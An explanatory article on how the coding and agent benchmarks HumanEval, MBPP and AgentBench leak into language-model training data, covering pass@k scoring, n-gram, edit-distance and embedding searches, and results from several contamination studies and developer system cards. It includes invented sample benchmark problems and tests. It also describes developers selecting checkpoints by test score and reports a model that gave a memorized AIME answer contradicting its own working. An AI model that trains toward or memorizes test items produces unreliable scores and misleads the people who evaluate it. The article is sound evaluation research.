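# Contamination of the coding and agent benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and AgentBench, and the case for held-out tests

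## The benchmarks and how their problems reach a model

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Researchers and companies have used the benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and AgentBench to rank large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. HumanEval and MBPP consist of short programming exercises in Python. AgentBench consists of longer tasks, such as querying a database or buying something on a simulated shopping site. All three are public, and developers train language models on text collected largely from the public web. A model may therefore have been trained on the problems or their answers before anyone tests it on them, which researchers call contamination. As a result, a high score may come from skill at programming, earlier exposure to the test, or both, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

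### Two sets of Python exercises

OpenAI published HumanEval in July 2021 together with Codex, a version of its GPT model with extra training on code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe 164 problems. Each has a function signature (the line that names the function and its inputs), a docstring (a description in English of what the function should do), a reference solution and several unit tests, 7.7 on average. A unit test runs the function on a chosen input and checks the result. Here is an invented problem in the same format:

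```python
def count_above(values: list, limit: int) -> int:
    """Return how many numbers in values are greater than limit.
    >>> count_above([4, 9, 2, 7], 5)
    2
    """
```

with these tests:

```python
assert count_above([4, 9, 2, 7], 5) == 2
assert count_above([], 3) == 0
assert count_above([5, 5, 5], 5) == 0
assert count_above([-1, 0, 1], -2) == 3
```

The model receives the first block and writes the body of the function. The grading program then runs the tests, and the answer counts as correct only if every one passes. The single line `return sum(1 for v in values if v > limit)` would pass, and so would a clumsy five-line loop. Chen and colleagues chose this method because comparing a model's code with a reference text penalises the many other programs that do the same job. A side effect is that the tests give the same result whether the model worked out the code or remembered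 it.

OpenAI had HumanEval's problems written by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main public code-sharing site, which already held solutions to problems from many sources. More than ten public repositories contained answers to exercises from the competition site Codeforces alone. Chen and colleagues added that a handwritten problem is not guaranteed to be new. But they had collected Codex's training files in May 2020, more than a year before HumanEval went online, so the first Codex cannot have learned from the benchmark's own files. Any model whose developer gathered code from GitHub after July 2021 could have learned from those files.

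Google released MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) a month later. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge to write 974 problems, each with a short description (usually one sentence), a solution and three tests. The median solution is five lines long. The prompt includes all three tests, whereas a HumanEval prompt contains at most a few examples in the docstring. Austin and colleagues set aside 500 problems for testing, 374 for training, 90 for validation and 10 as worked examples in prompts. They also corrected or confirmed 426 problems by hand, since some of the originals were ambiguous (one asked for the number of squares in a rectangle). The crowdworkers were free to consult the internet, so some of the problems may have closely resembled exercises already on the web. Google released all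 974 problems, including the test split.

### pass@k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce a working program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. The usual score takes account of this. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests, averaged over the problems. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate n attempts per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that pass, and compute for each problem

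1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 3 of them pass. For k = 2, there are C(7, 2) = 21 ways to draw two failures and C(10, 2) = 45 ways to draw two attempts, so the estimate is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, here 0.3. Using that 0.3 to estimate the k = 2 result as 1 − (1 − 0.3)² gives 0.51. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average, and they avoid it by making 200 attempts per problem and using the full formula.

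Scores depend heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval at pass@1 and 70.2% with 100 attempts per problem. On MBPP, Google's largest model, with 137 billion parameters, solved 59.6% of the test problems at least once in 80 attempts. Announcements and rankings nearly always report pass@1, and a percentage given without k usually means pass@1.

### AgentBench

An agent here is a language model that works in several steps, issuing a command, reading the result, and deciding what to do next. In *AgentBench*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) put together eight environments for testing agents and ran 27 models through them. Each problem takes roughly 5 to 50 exchanges between model and environment.

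| Environment | What the model has to do | Test problems | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Answer questions or make changes through a Linux command line | 144 | New |
| Database | Query and edit tables in the language SQL | 300 | New |
| Knowledge graph | Answer questions by exploring a huge store of linked facts | 150 | New |
| Digital card game | Win turn-based battles in the game Aquawar | 20 | New, from a 2021 student competition |
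| Lateral thinking puzzles | Work out a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions | 50 | New, with puzzles gathered from the web |
| House-holding | Carry out chores in a simulated home described in text | 50 | ALFWorld |
| Web shopping | Find and choose a product in a simulated shop | 200 | WebShop |
| Web browsing | Pick the right clicks and entries on web pages | 177 | Mind2Web |

AgentBench's measures differ by environment, and none of them is pass@k. Several are the share of tasks completed, while on the puzzles the model earns credit for each part of the story it recovers.

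Three of *AgentBench*'s environments reuse datasets that were already public in 2023, and its puzzles circulated on the web before anyone made a benchmark of them. Liu and colleagues at first published the environments, answers and checking scripts only for a development split of 269 problems and held back the test split of 1,091. The release notes for version 0.2 list the full data of both splits among the new material. Since October 2025, the benchmark's makers at Tsinghua University have also offered a version in THUDM's *AgentBench* repository with a different prompt style and only five of the eight environments, so two results under the name AgentBench may come from different tests.

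### Why everyone used the same public tests

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on one benchmark. The scores are comparable only if every model faces the same problems under the same scoring rule, which is easiest to arrange by putting the problems and scoring code online. HumanEval and MBPP were small, free and automatic to grade, whereas a new test was expensive to write. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) report in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* that a single good example of an instruction with matching code can cost dozens of US dollars. Anyone could also rerun the public benchmarks to check a published score, which is an advantage over a test that one company keeps private.

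As HumanEval and MBPP became popular, developers came under more pressure to report them. Matton and colleagues at the AI company Cohere observed that every major announcement of 2023 and 2024 that claimed advanced coding ability cited one or both benchmarks, and they called reporting the pair "mandatory" for a model to look competitive. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, see the same pressure in leaderboards generally, which reward higher scores more than openness about how developers obtained them.

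### How the problems get into training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large corpus. Google's MBPP models, for instance, learned from 2.97 billion documents, including 13.8 million web pages that mixed code with text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using methods that include supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it makes attempts, and a reward, often for code that passes tests, strengthens whatever led to success. Contamination occurs when test problems, their answers or close variants appear in the training material for any of these stages.

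The most obvious way for benchmark problems to enter training data is plain copying. Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for the HumanEval prompts and found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many hits were exact duplicates, which suggests that users had forked the original project, or made their own public copy of it. A developer who downloads GitHub in bulk collects these copies too. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) found solutions to a significant part of both HumanEval and MBPP in two open training corpora. Decontamination, the removal of such material before training, is far better at catching verbatim copies than solutions with renamed variables.

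Problems can also reach a model without the original benchmark files. People write blog posts about them, use them in teaching, and post solutions and argue over them in forums. Reddy and Karmakar list such material as a separate mechanism because it preserves the structure of a problem while changing its wording. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add derivative datasets, which include an old benchmark under a new name, so a developer who excludes HumanEval by name can still train on it.

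Benchmark problems can also reach a model less visibly, through a company's own customers. Outsiders test a commercial model by sending it benchmark problems. If the company later samples real usage, has people annotate it and trains on the result, the problems enter the training data as ordinary user requests, often reworded. Matton and colleagues gave an unnamed commercial system fragments of HumanEval prompts that left the task unclear, and it returned the exact reference solution. This is good evidence that the system had memorized the solution, but weaker evidence that the problems came from user requests, since training on the copies on GitHub would produce the same behaviour.

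Synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model, is harder to check for contamination. In a typical pipeline, the developer collects programming prompts, has an existing model answer them and write tests, and keeps the answers that pass. If the existing model was trained on HumanEval problems, its output may contain lightly altered versions of them, and a filter that looks for matching text will miss many of these. Matton and colleagues examined evol-instruct, a popular synthetic set of about 110,000 prompts, and found many that were equivalent in meaning to HumanEval problems. When they added the set to the fine-tuning data for one of Cohere's models, its HumanEval score rose by 9 points and its MBPP score by 2, while its score on 161 newly written problems did not change.

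Matton and colleagues acknowledge that this result could have arisen without a leak. Only so many short, self-contained interview questions exist, and a hundred thousand synthetic ones may cover most of them. The new problems were also harder, so a gain confined to easy exercises would not have shown up there. The result shows that the 9-point gain did not carry over to the harder set, but not that evol-instruct contained HumanEval in any deliberate or traceable sense. Distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, raises the same difficulty. Al-Lawati and colleagues count it among the indirect ways that even a benchmark with restricted access can reach a model. A developer can also put the test into the training data on purpose, though Matton and colleagues note that intent makes no difference to the score's value.

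The last route is the use of benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release, which can inflate a score even if the training data contains no test material. During training a developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints. If HumanEval scores decide which one is released, the choice will depend partly on ability and partly on luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints each solve any given problem with probability 0.8. On 164 problems, chance alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the best score would be roughly 6 points above the true 80%. Real checkpoints of one model succeed and fail on mostly the same problems, so the actual inflation is smaller, but the bias is always upward. Matton and colleagues compare the practice to p-hacking, in which a scientist tries many analyses and reports the one that worked. They count it as contamination,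 which they define as any procedure that leaves the test no longer unseen. Under the narrower definition, which requires test material in the training data, it is a separate source of inflation, meaning the part of a score that comes from exposure to the test rather than from the ability the test is supposed to measure.

### Practising for the test

Training a model on the kind of task a benchmark contains is legitimate, unlike training it on the benchmark's own test problems. Austin and colleagues reported fine-tuning their models on MBPP's 374 training problems, which raised performance on the 500 separate test problems by about 10 percentage points for most model sizes. OpenAI likewise trained Codex-S, a variant of Codex, on correct standalone functions, and pass@1 on HumanEval rose from 28.8% to 37.7%.

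Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, use "benchleaking" for the entry of a benchmark's own test examples into training. They use "benchmaxxing" for optimisation towards a benchmark without its test examples, for instance by generating similar exercises, tuning a model to the expected answer format or guessing what the grading program rewards. Benchmaxxing can still mislead a reader even if the model never had the answers, because the skill may be narrow, so it matters how far the benefit extends beyond the format of the test. Qin and colleagues ran two recent models on 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering jobs, and on versions of the same tasks with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may simply be harder, so over-familiarity need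 not explain the whole drop.

The line between practice and contamination is clearer in principle than in a real training set. A synthetic exercise may be written as practice but ask for the same function as a HumanEval problem, with different wording and variable names. Training on it still has the effect of contamination, so a workable definition has to include close variants.

### Where the scores stand in 2025 and 2026

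The strongest chat models solve almost all of HumanEval's problems. The results table in OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test scripts, lists scores of 90 to 91% for the 2024 versions of GPT-4o, 94.5% for GPT-4.1 and 99.3% for o4-mini at its highest reasoning setting. It also lists 88.4% for o3 at the high setting, although o3 beats o4-mini in the same table on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge. This ordering is a reason not to read much into differences near the top of the scale. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 of a point, and at a true rate of 94% the standard error is nearly 2 points. OpenAI stopped adding new models to the table in July 2025. The evidence for MBPP is thinner, but CodeSOTA, a third-party tracker, lists several 2025 chat models between 90 and 95%.

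Frontier companies now advertise their scores on other tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, collects the coding scores that vendors reported for models released between January 2025 and October 2026. The headline scores for recent flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come from DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and the SWE-bench family, including SWE-bench Verified (repair tasks from real software projects).

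HumanEval and MBPP now appear mainly in reports on base models and smaller open models. DeepSeek still includes HumanEval in the model card for its V4 series, with scores of 69.5% for the Flash base model and 76.8% for Pro. The Indian company Sarvam reports 92.1% for its Sarvam-30B, according to the tracker LLM Reference. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the small Metis-1.6 models, uses HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which keep the original questions and add more tests per question. Small models still score well below the maximum on HumanEval+, with Qwen3 8B at 48.8% and OLMoE at 7.9%.

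Scores near the maximum are a separate problem, called saturation. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets the threshold at the point where a critical mass of models exceeds 90%, after which the benchmark no longer separates the leaders. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats contamination as a related but distinct problem that speeds up saturation. Either can occur without the other. Models that can carry out long engineering jobs would probably write most of HumanEval's short functions correctly even if they had never seen them, so the test would be saturated without being contaminated. A hard test can leak and still produce low scores if a model has absorbed only some of the answers. One remedy for saturation is to use harder problems, such as those in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier language models had not outperformed the average human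 rater. Harder problems restore the spread between models, but they can still end up in the next training corpus.

A HumanEval score alone indicates little about contamination, as base models from 2026 show. Qin and colleagues measured 100% on HumanEval for Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base and 76.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When they let both models keep writing after answering, ERNIE reproduced 96% of the HumanEval problems word for word, along with their reference solutions, and DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

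## Searching the training data for test problems

The most direct way to find contamination is to search the training data for the test problems. Most companies keep that data secret, so outside researchers search the few large open collections, and developers search their own. Both must decide how similar a training document must be to a test problem to count as a match, and this choice can greatly affect the result. For StarCoder, a family of code models with open training data, published estimates of how much of HumanEval that data contains range from 1.8% to 18.9%.

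### Four ways to compare

Suppose the first line below is a benchmark's reference solution, and the other two appear in training data. All three count how many numbers in a list exceed some limit.

```python
return sum(1 for v in values if v > limit)      # reference solution
return sum(1 for x in nums if x > cutoff)       # same code, new names
return len([n for n in data if n > threshold])  # same job, new code
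```

The most common method, which is simple and fast, looks for n-grams that occur in both the training data and the test problem. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the units in which a model reads text). If every name, number and symbol counts as one token, the reference solution has 13. The only run it shares with the second line is its first five tokens, so a filter that looks for 10 or 13 in a row misses the match. The method also raises false alarms. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, show two different algebra questions that an n-gram filter matches because both end in the same list of true-or-false options.

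Edit distance can be used to match texts despite small differences. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, and dividing it by the length of the texts gives a similarity score. Turning the first line into the second takes about a dozen edits for a length of 42 characters, so the two still count as fairly similar. Long variable names or a different layout would lower the score, even though the program would be the same.

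A third method compares syntax trees. A syntax tree records a program's structure, meaning which operations apply to which inputs, and leaves out names and spacing. The first two lines have the same tree, but the third has a different one, so this method can miss it. Syntax trees also leave out comments, which in Python are any text after a # sign, so the method can miss code that has been commented out. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, by Martin Riddell, Ansong Ni and Arman Cohan of Yale University, describes a near-verbatim copy of one MBPP solution in the training data with most of its lines commented out. On a scale from 0 to 100, its text similarity was 91 and its tree similarity was 0. For another MBPP solution, which checks whether all the numbers in a list differ, the researchers found a function with the same structure and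 different names that scored 79 on text and 93 on structure.

Embeddings can also detect the third line. An embedding model turns a passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how close they are. A cut-off is hard to choose because two unrelated questions on one narrow subject can score higher than a question and its paraphrase. Yang and colleagues therefore use embeddings only to pick the few closest training items for each test problem. They then use a strong language model to check whether the two problems in each pair are the same.

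### HumanEval and MBPP in two open corpora

Riddell and colleagues searched two training corpora for the reference solutions to all 164 HumanEval problems and MBPP's 500 test problems, combining edit distance with syntax trees to find matches. They searched the 95-gigabyte GitHub part of the Pile, a general training corpus from 2020, and the 60-gigabyte Python part of StarCoderData, a corpus of public code. They then examined the scores of Pythia and CodeGen-NL, which had trained on the Pile, and StarCoderBase, which had trained on StarCoderData. All three are base models, so undisclosed post-training data could not affect the comparison.

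The search had two stages. The first moved a window as long as the reference solution through each file one character at a time and computed the edit similarity at each position. Comparing whole files would have taken less processor time, but the other functions in a file would have hidden the match. Searching StarCoderData's Python files for MBPP took an estimated 520,000 hours of processor time. In the second stage, Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in programming courses, compared the syntax trees of the 500 closest passages for each problem with that of the reference solution. A problem's final score was the higher of its two similarities, and a score of 100 counted as an exact match.

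StarCoderData contained exact matches for 18.9% of HumanEval and 20.8% of MBPP, even though its developers had already removed text that matched either benchmark. The figures for the Pile were 12.2% and 3.6%. The Pile is older than both benchmarks, so its matches cannot be copies of them. They must be ordinary functions that happen to match a reference solution, or code that a benchmark's writers had seen online.

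The table gives the percentage of problems that the largest model in each family solved, first on the whole benchmark and then after removing problems with close matches. The share of problems removed is in brackets.

| Benchmark | Model | All problems | Exact matches removed | Matches above 90 removed | Matches above 80 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | StarCoderBase-15.5B | 30.5 | 22.6 (18.9%) | 15.2 (39.6%) | 20.0 (63.4%) |
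| HumanEval | Pythia-12B | 9.8 | 4.2 (12.2%) | 2.9 (15.9%) | 1.7 (29.9%) |
| HumanEval | CodeGen-NL-16B | 14.6 | 8.3 (12.2%) | 5.8 (15.9%) | 3.5 (29.9%) |
| MBPP | StarCoderBase-15.5B | 41.6 | 33.8 (20.8%) | 32.5 (32.2%) | 29.7 (50.8%) |
| MBPP | Pythia-12B | 17.8 | 17.0 (3.6%) | 16.6 (6.9%) | 15.8 (11.4%) |
| MBPP | CodeGen-NL-16B | 19.6 | 18.4 (3.6%) | 17.4 (6.9%) | 16.5 (11.4%) |

In the first row, StarCoderBase solved 50 of all 164 problems (30.5%) and 30 of the 133 without exact matches (22.6%). It therefore solved 20 of the 31 problems with exact matches, or about 64%, nearly three times its rate on the rest.

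The same subtraction gives the results for looser matches. StarCoderBase solved 15 of the 34 HumanEval problems (44%) whose best match scored above 90 but below 100. It solved only 3 of the 39 (8%) whose best match scored from 80 to 90, which is lower than its 20% on problems with no match above 80. A score in the 80s therefore seems to reflect little more than the tendency of short Python functions to look alike.

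Removing matched problems also changes the gaps between models. On MBPP, StarCoderBase leads Pythia by 23.8 points on the full test and by 13.9 after every problem with a match score above 80 is removed. The order of the three models stays the same.

### Whether the matched problems were easier

The 64% alone does not show that exposure helped. Programmers write simple functions more often than complex ones, so the problems with matches may be easy for any model. To check this, Riddell and colleagues gave the same problems to models trained on the other corpus.

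The MBPP results support the view that exposure to test problems raised scores. StarCoderData had exact matches for 104 of the test problems, and the Pile had matches for only 2 of those. CodeGen-NL-16B, which was trained on the Pile, solved 11.5% of the 104 and 21.7% of the others, so the matched problems were harder for a model trained on almost none of them. StarCoderBase, which was trained on StarCoderData, solved 71.2% of the 104.

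The check is much less convincing for HumanEval. CodeGen-NL-16B solved 48.4% of the 31 problems with matches in StarCoderData and 6.8% of the rest. This is partly because 16 of the 31 also had matches in the Pile. But the published counts imply that the model solved between 3 and 7 of the other 15 (20 to 47%), compared with 4 to 7% of the problems with no match in either corpus. These are small samples, and the Pile may hold further solutions outside its GitHub part. Still, some of the 31 problems were probably easier than average, so exposure probably doesn't explain all of the fall from 30.5% to 22.6%. Riddell and colleagues conclude that the link between matches and scores does not depend on difficulty. Their data support this for MBPP but not clearly for HumanEval.

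The search also missed training examples that solve a problem differently, because it looked for only one reference solution per problem. And some matches don't help a model. For example, one MBPP problem asks for the closest number smaller than n, and the answer is n − 1. Similar code occurs at least ten times in StarCoderData, yet StarCoderBase got the problem wrong, perhaps because nothing in the training data connected such a common expression with the problem's description.

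### Rephrased test problems

Yang and colleagues measured how much training on reworded copies of a benchmark can raise a model's score. They had a strong language model rewrite the HumanEval problems with new names, coding style and implementation, and repeated the rewrite whenever an overlap filter caught the result. They also translated the problems from Python into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. Then they fine-tuned CodeLlama, an open code model, on the rewritten problems and tested it on the originals.

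Training on the rephrased Python raised the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama's HumanEval score from 36.0% to 81.1%. GPT-4, a far stronger model, scored 67.0%. Training on the C translations alone raised CodeLlama's score only to 48.2%, and training on all five translations raised it to 67.1%. These gains are close to a worst case because the model trained on concentrated test material, whereas the same problems would be a tiny fraction of the text in a pretraining corpus.

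Yang and colleagues also tested the detection methods on 100 matching and 100 random pairs of problems for each kind of rewrite. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged pairs that match) and recall (the share of matching pairs that the method flags). A perfect method scores 1.

| Method | Verbatim copy | Rephrased Python | Translated to C | Translated to JavaScript |
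|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from CodeLlama | 0.966 | 0.903 | 0.438 | 0.503 |
| Embeddings from Multi-QA BERT | 0.985 | 0.938 | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Embeddings plus a model as judge | 1 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

The zeros for rephrased Python are largely expected, because the experiment was designed to produce rewrites that escape such a filter. The judge detected nearly all of these rewrites, which is more informative.

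In real training data, the judge found rephrased versions of 15.9% of HumanEval in a 2.4-gigabyte sample of StarCoderData and 8.5% in a 16-gigabyte sample of RedPajama, another open pretraining corpus. It found 18.9% in a 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack, the collection from which StarCoderData comes. The Yale figure for StarCoderData is also 18.9%, but this is a coincidence. The judge found 12.8% in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 fine-tuning examples written by an OpenAI model. One of the CodeAlpaca matches is an exercise to sum all numbers from 1 to n, which is also a HumanEval problem. As with evol-instruct, the exercise is so common that it need not have come from HumanEval.

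### Why one study found ten times less

The 1.8% estimate for HumanEval comes from *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025), which compared 83 software-engineering benchmarks with StarCoder's training data. To search 1.7 trillion pairs quickly, the study used MinHash, which reduces each text to a short fingerprint, to find candidates with a high Jaccard similarity. Jaccard similarity here is the number of two-token sequences that two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. Eight annotators reviewed the pairs that scored above 0.7 and confirmed 1,950 of 6,691 as duplicates.

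A search of StarCoder's training data found 3 of HumanEval's 164 problems (1.8%), 4 of MBPP's 974 (0.4%) and 53 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified (10.6%). It also found all 40 of the small, buggy programs in QuixBugs, because the data included a copy of that benchmark's repository.

The gap between 1.8% and 18.9% is mostly due to differences in search method. Suppose a solution contains 40 distinct two-token sequences, and someone has pasted it unchanged into a file that contains 400. The Jaccard similarity is 40/400, or 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.7. Zhou and colleagues compared benchmark problems with whole files, so they could find a HumanEval problem only where it made up most of a file. Riddell and colleagues at Yale searched inside files. They did not check matches by hand before counting them, and they acknowledge that some of their perfect matches are false. The 1.8% figure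 is a cautious minimum, and a developer who quotes a similar figure has not ruled out short solutions inside longer files.

Zhou and colleagues also report that StarCoder-7B's pass@1 on APPS, a set of programming-contest problems, was 4.9 times as high on leaked problems as on the others. They did not adjust for difficulty, so this ratio is not a measure of inflation. (Their leakage figure for APPS has an error as well: they give 108 problems out of 10,000 as 10.8%, when it would be 1.1%.)

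### Soft contamination

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report the broadest search so far, which also uses the broadest definition of a match. They looked for semantic duplicates, training examples that are worded differently from a test problem but teach a model what it needs to solve that problem. They call training on these duplicates soft contamination. They searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data for Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with open training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test problem, they used embeddings to select up to 100 close candidates from each of five datasets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged each problem-candidate pair, and a second Gemini model rechecked the pairs that the first had flagged.

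Every MBPP problem tested had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of a set of Codeforces problems. Some duplicates do the same task, such as a line of C that computes the volume of a sphere, which MBPP asks for in Python. Others share only an algorithm. For example, one MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a string, and its "duplicate" asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. In a sample of 1,200 MBPP pairs, 43% shared an algorithm but had different problem statements, and only 2% were nearly word for word. By this standard, an introductory programming course would contain duplicates of much of MBPP, so the 100% figure mainly shows that MBPP's problems are common ones.

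Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether such duplicates raise scores by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on material from half of MBPP. Without fine-tuning, the model solved 46.4% of the problems. Fine-tuning on exact copies raised this to 63.0% on the half used for training and 48.8% on the other half. With semantic duplicates written by Claude Opus 4.5, the model solved 55.1% of the half used for training and 53.6% of the other half. The standard errors are about 3.4 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Fine-tuning on examples that resembled MBPP problems without duplicating them had little effect.

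The researchers call a gain shallow if it extends to other problems in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The MBPP gain is not shallow in this sense, because training on MBPP's semantic duplicates also raised the HumanEval score, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The model may have learned something general about writing short Python functions, or benefited from the quality of Claude's solutions.

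The evidence for shallow gains is better on MuSR, a test in which the model solves murder mysteries. The training data contained about 4 duplicates per test problem in every 10,000 examples, the rate Spiesberger and colleagues estimate for MBPP in real data. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on mysteries they had not trained on than they did when trained without duplicates. Olmo 3 showed no gain on a second set of mysteries, but its score there was close to chance, so that control is weak.

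### Grading the overlap

A single contamination percentage hides large differences between matches if it counts both a sphere-volume formula and a loosely related algorithm. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) sorts pairs of programming tasks into four groups: functionally identical, nearly identical, shared logic and unrelated. The system first uses a language model to rewrite both task descriptions in a common format. It then uses embeddings to classify the clear cases at either end of the scale and a language model to label the pairs in between. Finally, it discards trivial tasks such as adding up a list.

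To test TRACER, two of the three researchers labelled 540 pairs by hand, taking the tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench (another coding benchmark) and from three post-training datasets. With GPT-5 as the judge, TRACER separated overlapping from unrelated pairs with an F1 of 0.92. An adaptation of the Yale method reached 0.65, and the Berkeley-led judge of Yang and colleagues reached 0.29. The Berkeley-led judge raised no false alarms but found only 17% of the overlapping pairs. Much of this gap comes from how overlap was defined, since 128 of the 265 overlapping pairs were in the shared-logic group and Yang and colleagues had built their tool to find rephrasings.

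The two 2026 papers disagree about how to treat trivial tasks. Di and colleagues remove them because they turn up everywhere and are weak evidence of a leak. Spiesberger and colleagues keep them, and without them MBPP would be unlikely to reach 100%. There is good reason to drop such tasks when tracing how a benchmark entered a dataset, but they need to be kept when measuring how much of an MBPP score reflects practice on the same tasks.

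Cost limits all searches that use a model as judge. Di and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5 check all 171,654 candidate pairs would cost about $1,636. Using embeddings to narrow down the candidates cuts this to 13,489 pairs and $129. Those pairs came from three fairly small post-training datasets, and a pretraining corpus is far larger.

### What developers disclose about their own searches

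OpenAI set a pattern with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its paper on GPT-3. The company looked for overlaps between each benchmark and the training data, removed the affected problems, and compared the score on the remaining "clean" subset with the score on the full benchmark. For a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half of the problems had a possible overlap, yet most scores hardly changed. Some overlaps were spurious, such as palindromes like "kayak" in a word-unscrambling test. The comparison can also miss contamination. If the search overlooks rephrased copies in the training data, the matching problems stay in the supposedly clean subset. Exposure then raises both scores, and the difference between them can be small even when inflation is large.

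For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI again measured the overlap between academic benchmarks and pretraining data. Yang and colleagues cite its figure for HumanEval as 25% and describe the test as a search for shared 50-character strings. Such a search can miss rewritten solutions, so actual exposure could be higher. OpenAI also disclosed that it had included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's training data, and it advised readers to take this into account when interpreting the score.

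Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes three training-data filters. The first removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. The second, for longer problems, removed documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token runs overlapped with a test. The third removed files that contained a canary string, a unique code that benchmark makers insert so that developers can exclude their files. Staff then searched the remaining data by hand for fragments of the benchmarks. The card reports low contamination for many tests but gives no percentages for individual tests. It has no HumanEval or MBPP score, and the first filter covered only the benchmarks that Anthropic runs, so the card supports no conclusion about those two.

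Anthropic also reports a case in which its search failed. On a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's reasoning ended with the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671. The model then answered 237, which was correct but did not follow from its working. Anthropic later found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers still in the training data.

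Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often filters of this kind miss rewritten material. They ran reconstructions of the published procedures on the semantic duplicates from Olmo 3's data. Anthropic's procedure removed 0.04% of the MBPP duplicates, Olmo's own removed 0.10%, and GPT-4's 50-character match removed 0.27%. All the methods they tried together removed 0.57%. Many of these duplicates differ too much from the test problems for any text filter to catch, and a developer might reasonably want to keep them. But Olmo's filter also missed plain copies. Olmo's reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reported a score. The team corrected this after outsiders found the copies in the published data.

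## Checking a model whose training data is secret

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models. They can send a model prompts and read its replies, and some services also return the probability the model gave to each token. Researchers have developed several tests for contamination that work with this limited access.

| Test | What the tester computes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
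| Completion | How closely the model's continuation matches the hidden rest of a problem | Text only |
| Rewording | How much more probable the original wording is than reworded versions | Probabilities for text the tester supplies |
| Repeated answers (CDD) | The share of sampled answers that nearly match the model's most likely answer | Text only |
| Examples in the prompt (CoDeC) | The share of problems that become less probable when another problem from the same benchmark comes first | Probabilities for text the tester supplies |

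Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run all of these tests. Closed services often return no probabilities, or only those of the few most likely tokens at each step, so outsiders can usually run only the two tests that rely on text alone. The published coding benchmark results below all concern HumanEval, because none of these studies tested a model for exposure to MBPP.

### Asking for the rest of a problem

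In a completion test, the tester gives the model the start of a benchmark problem and compares its continuation with the real one. A match is informative only if the model could not have worked out the missing part. A model that had never seen the invented `count_above` problem from the first section could guess from the function's name that the docstring describes counting numbers above a limit, but it could hardly guess that the first example uses the list `[4, 9, 2, 7]` and the limit 5. A model that writes those numbers has almost certainly trained on the problem or a copy of it. OpenAI looked for such details when it probed three models for knowledge of SWE-bench Verified. A canary string is also useful because a model could hardly guess it.

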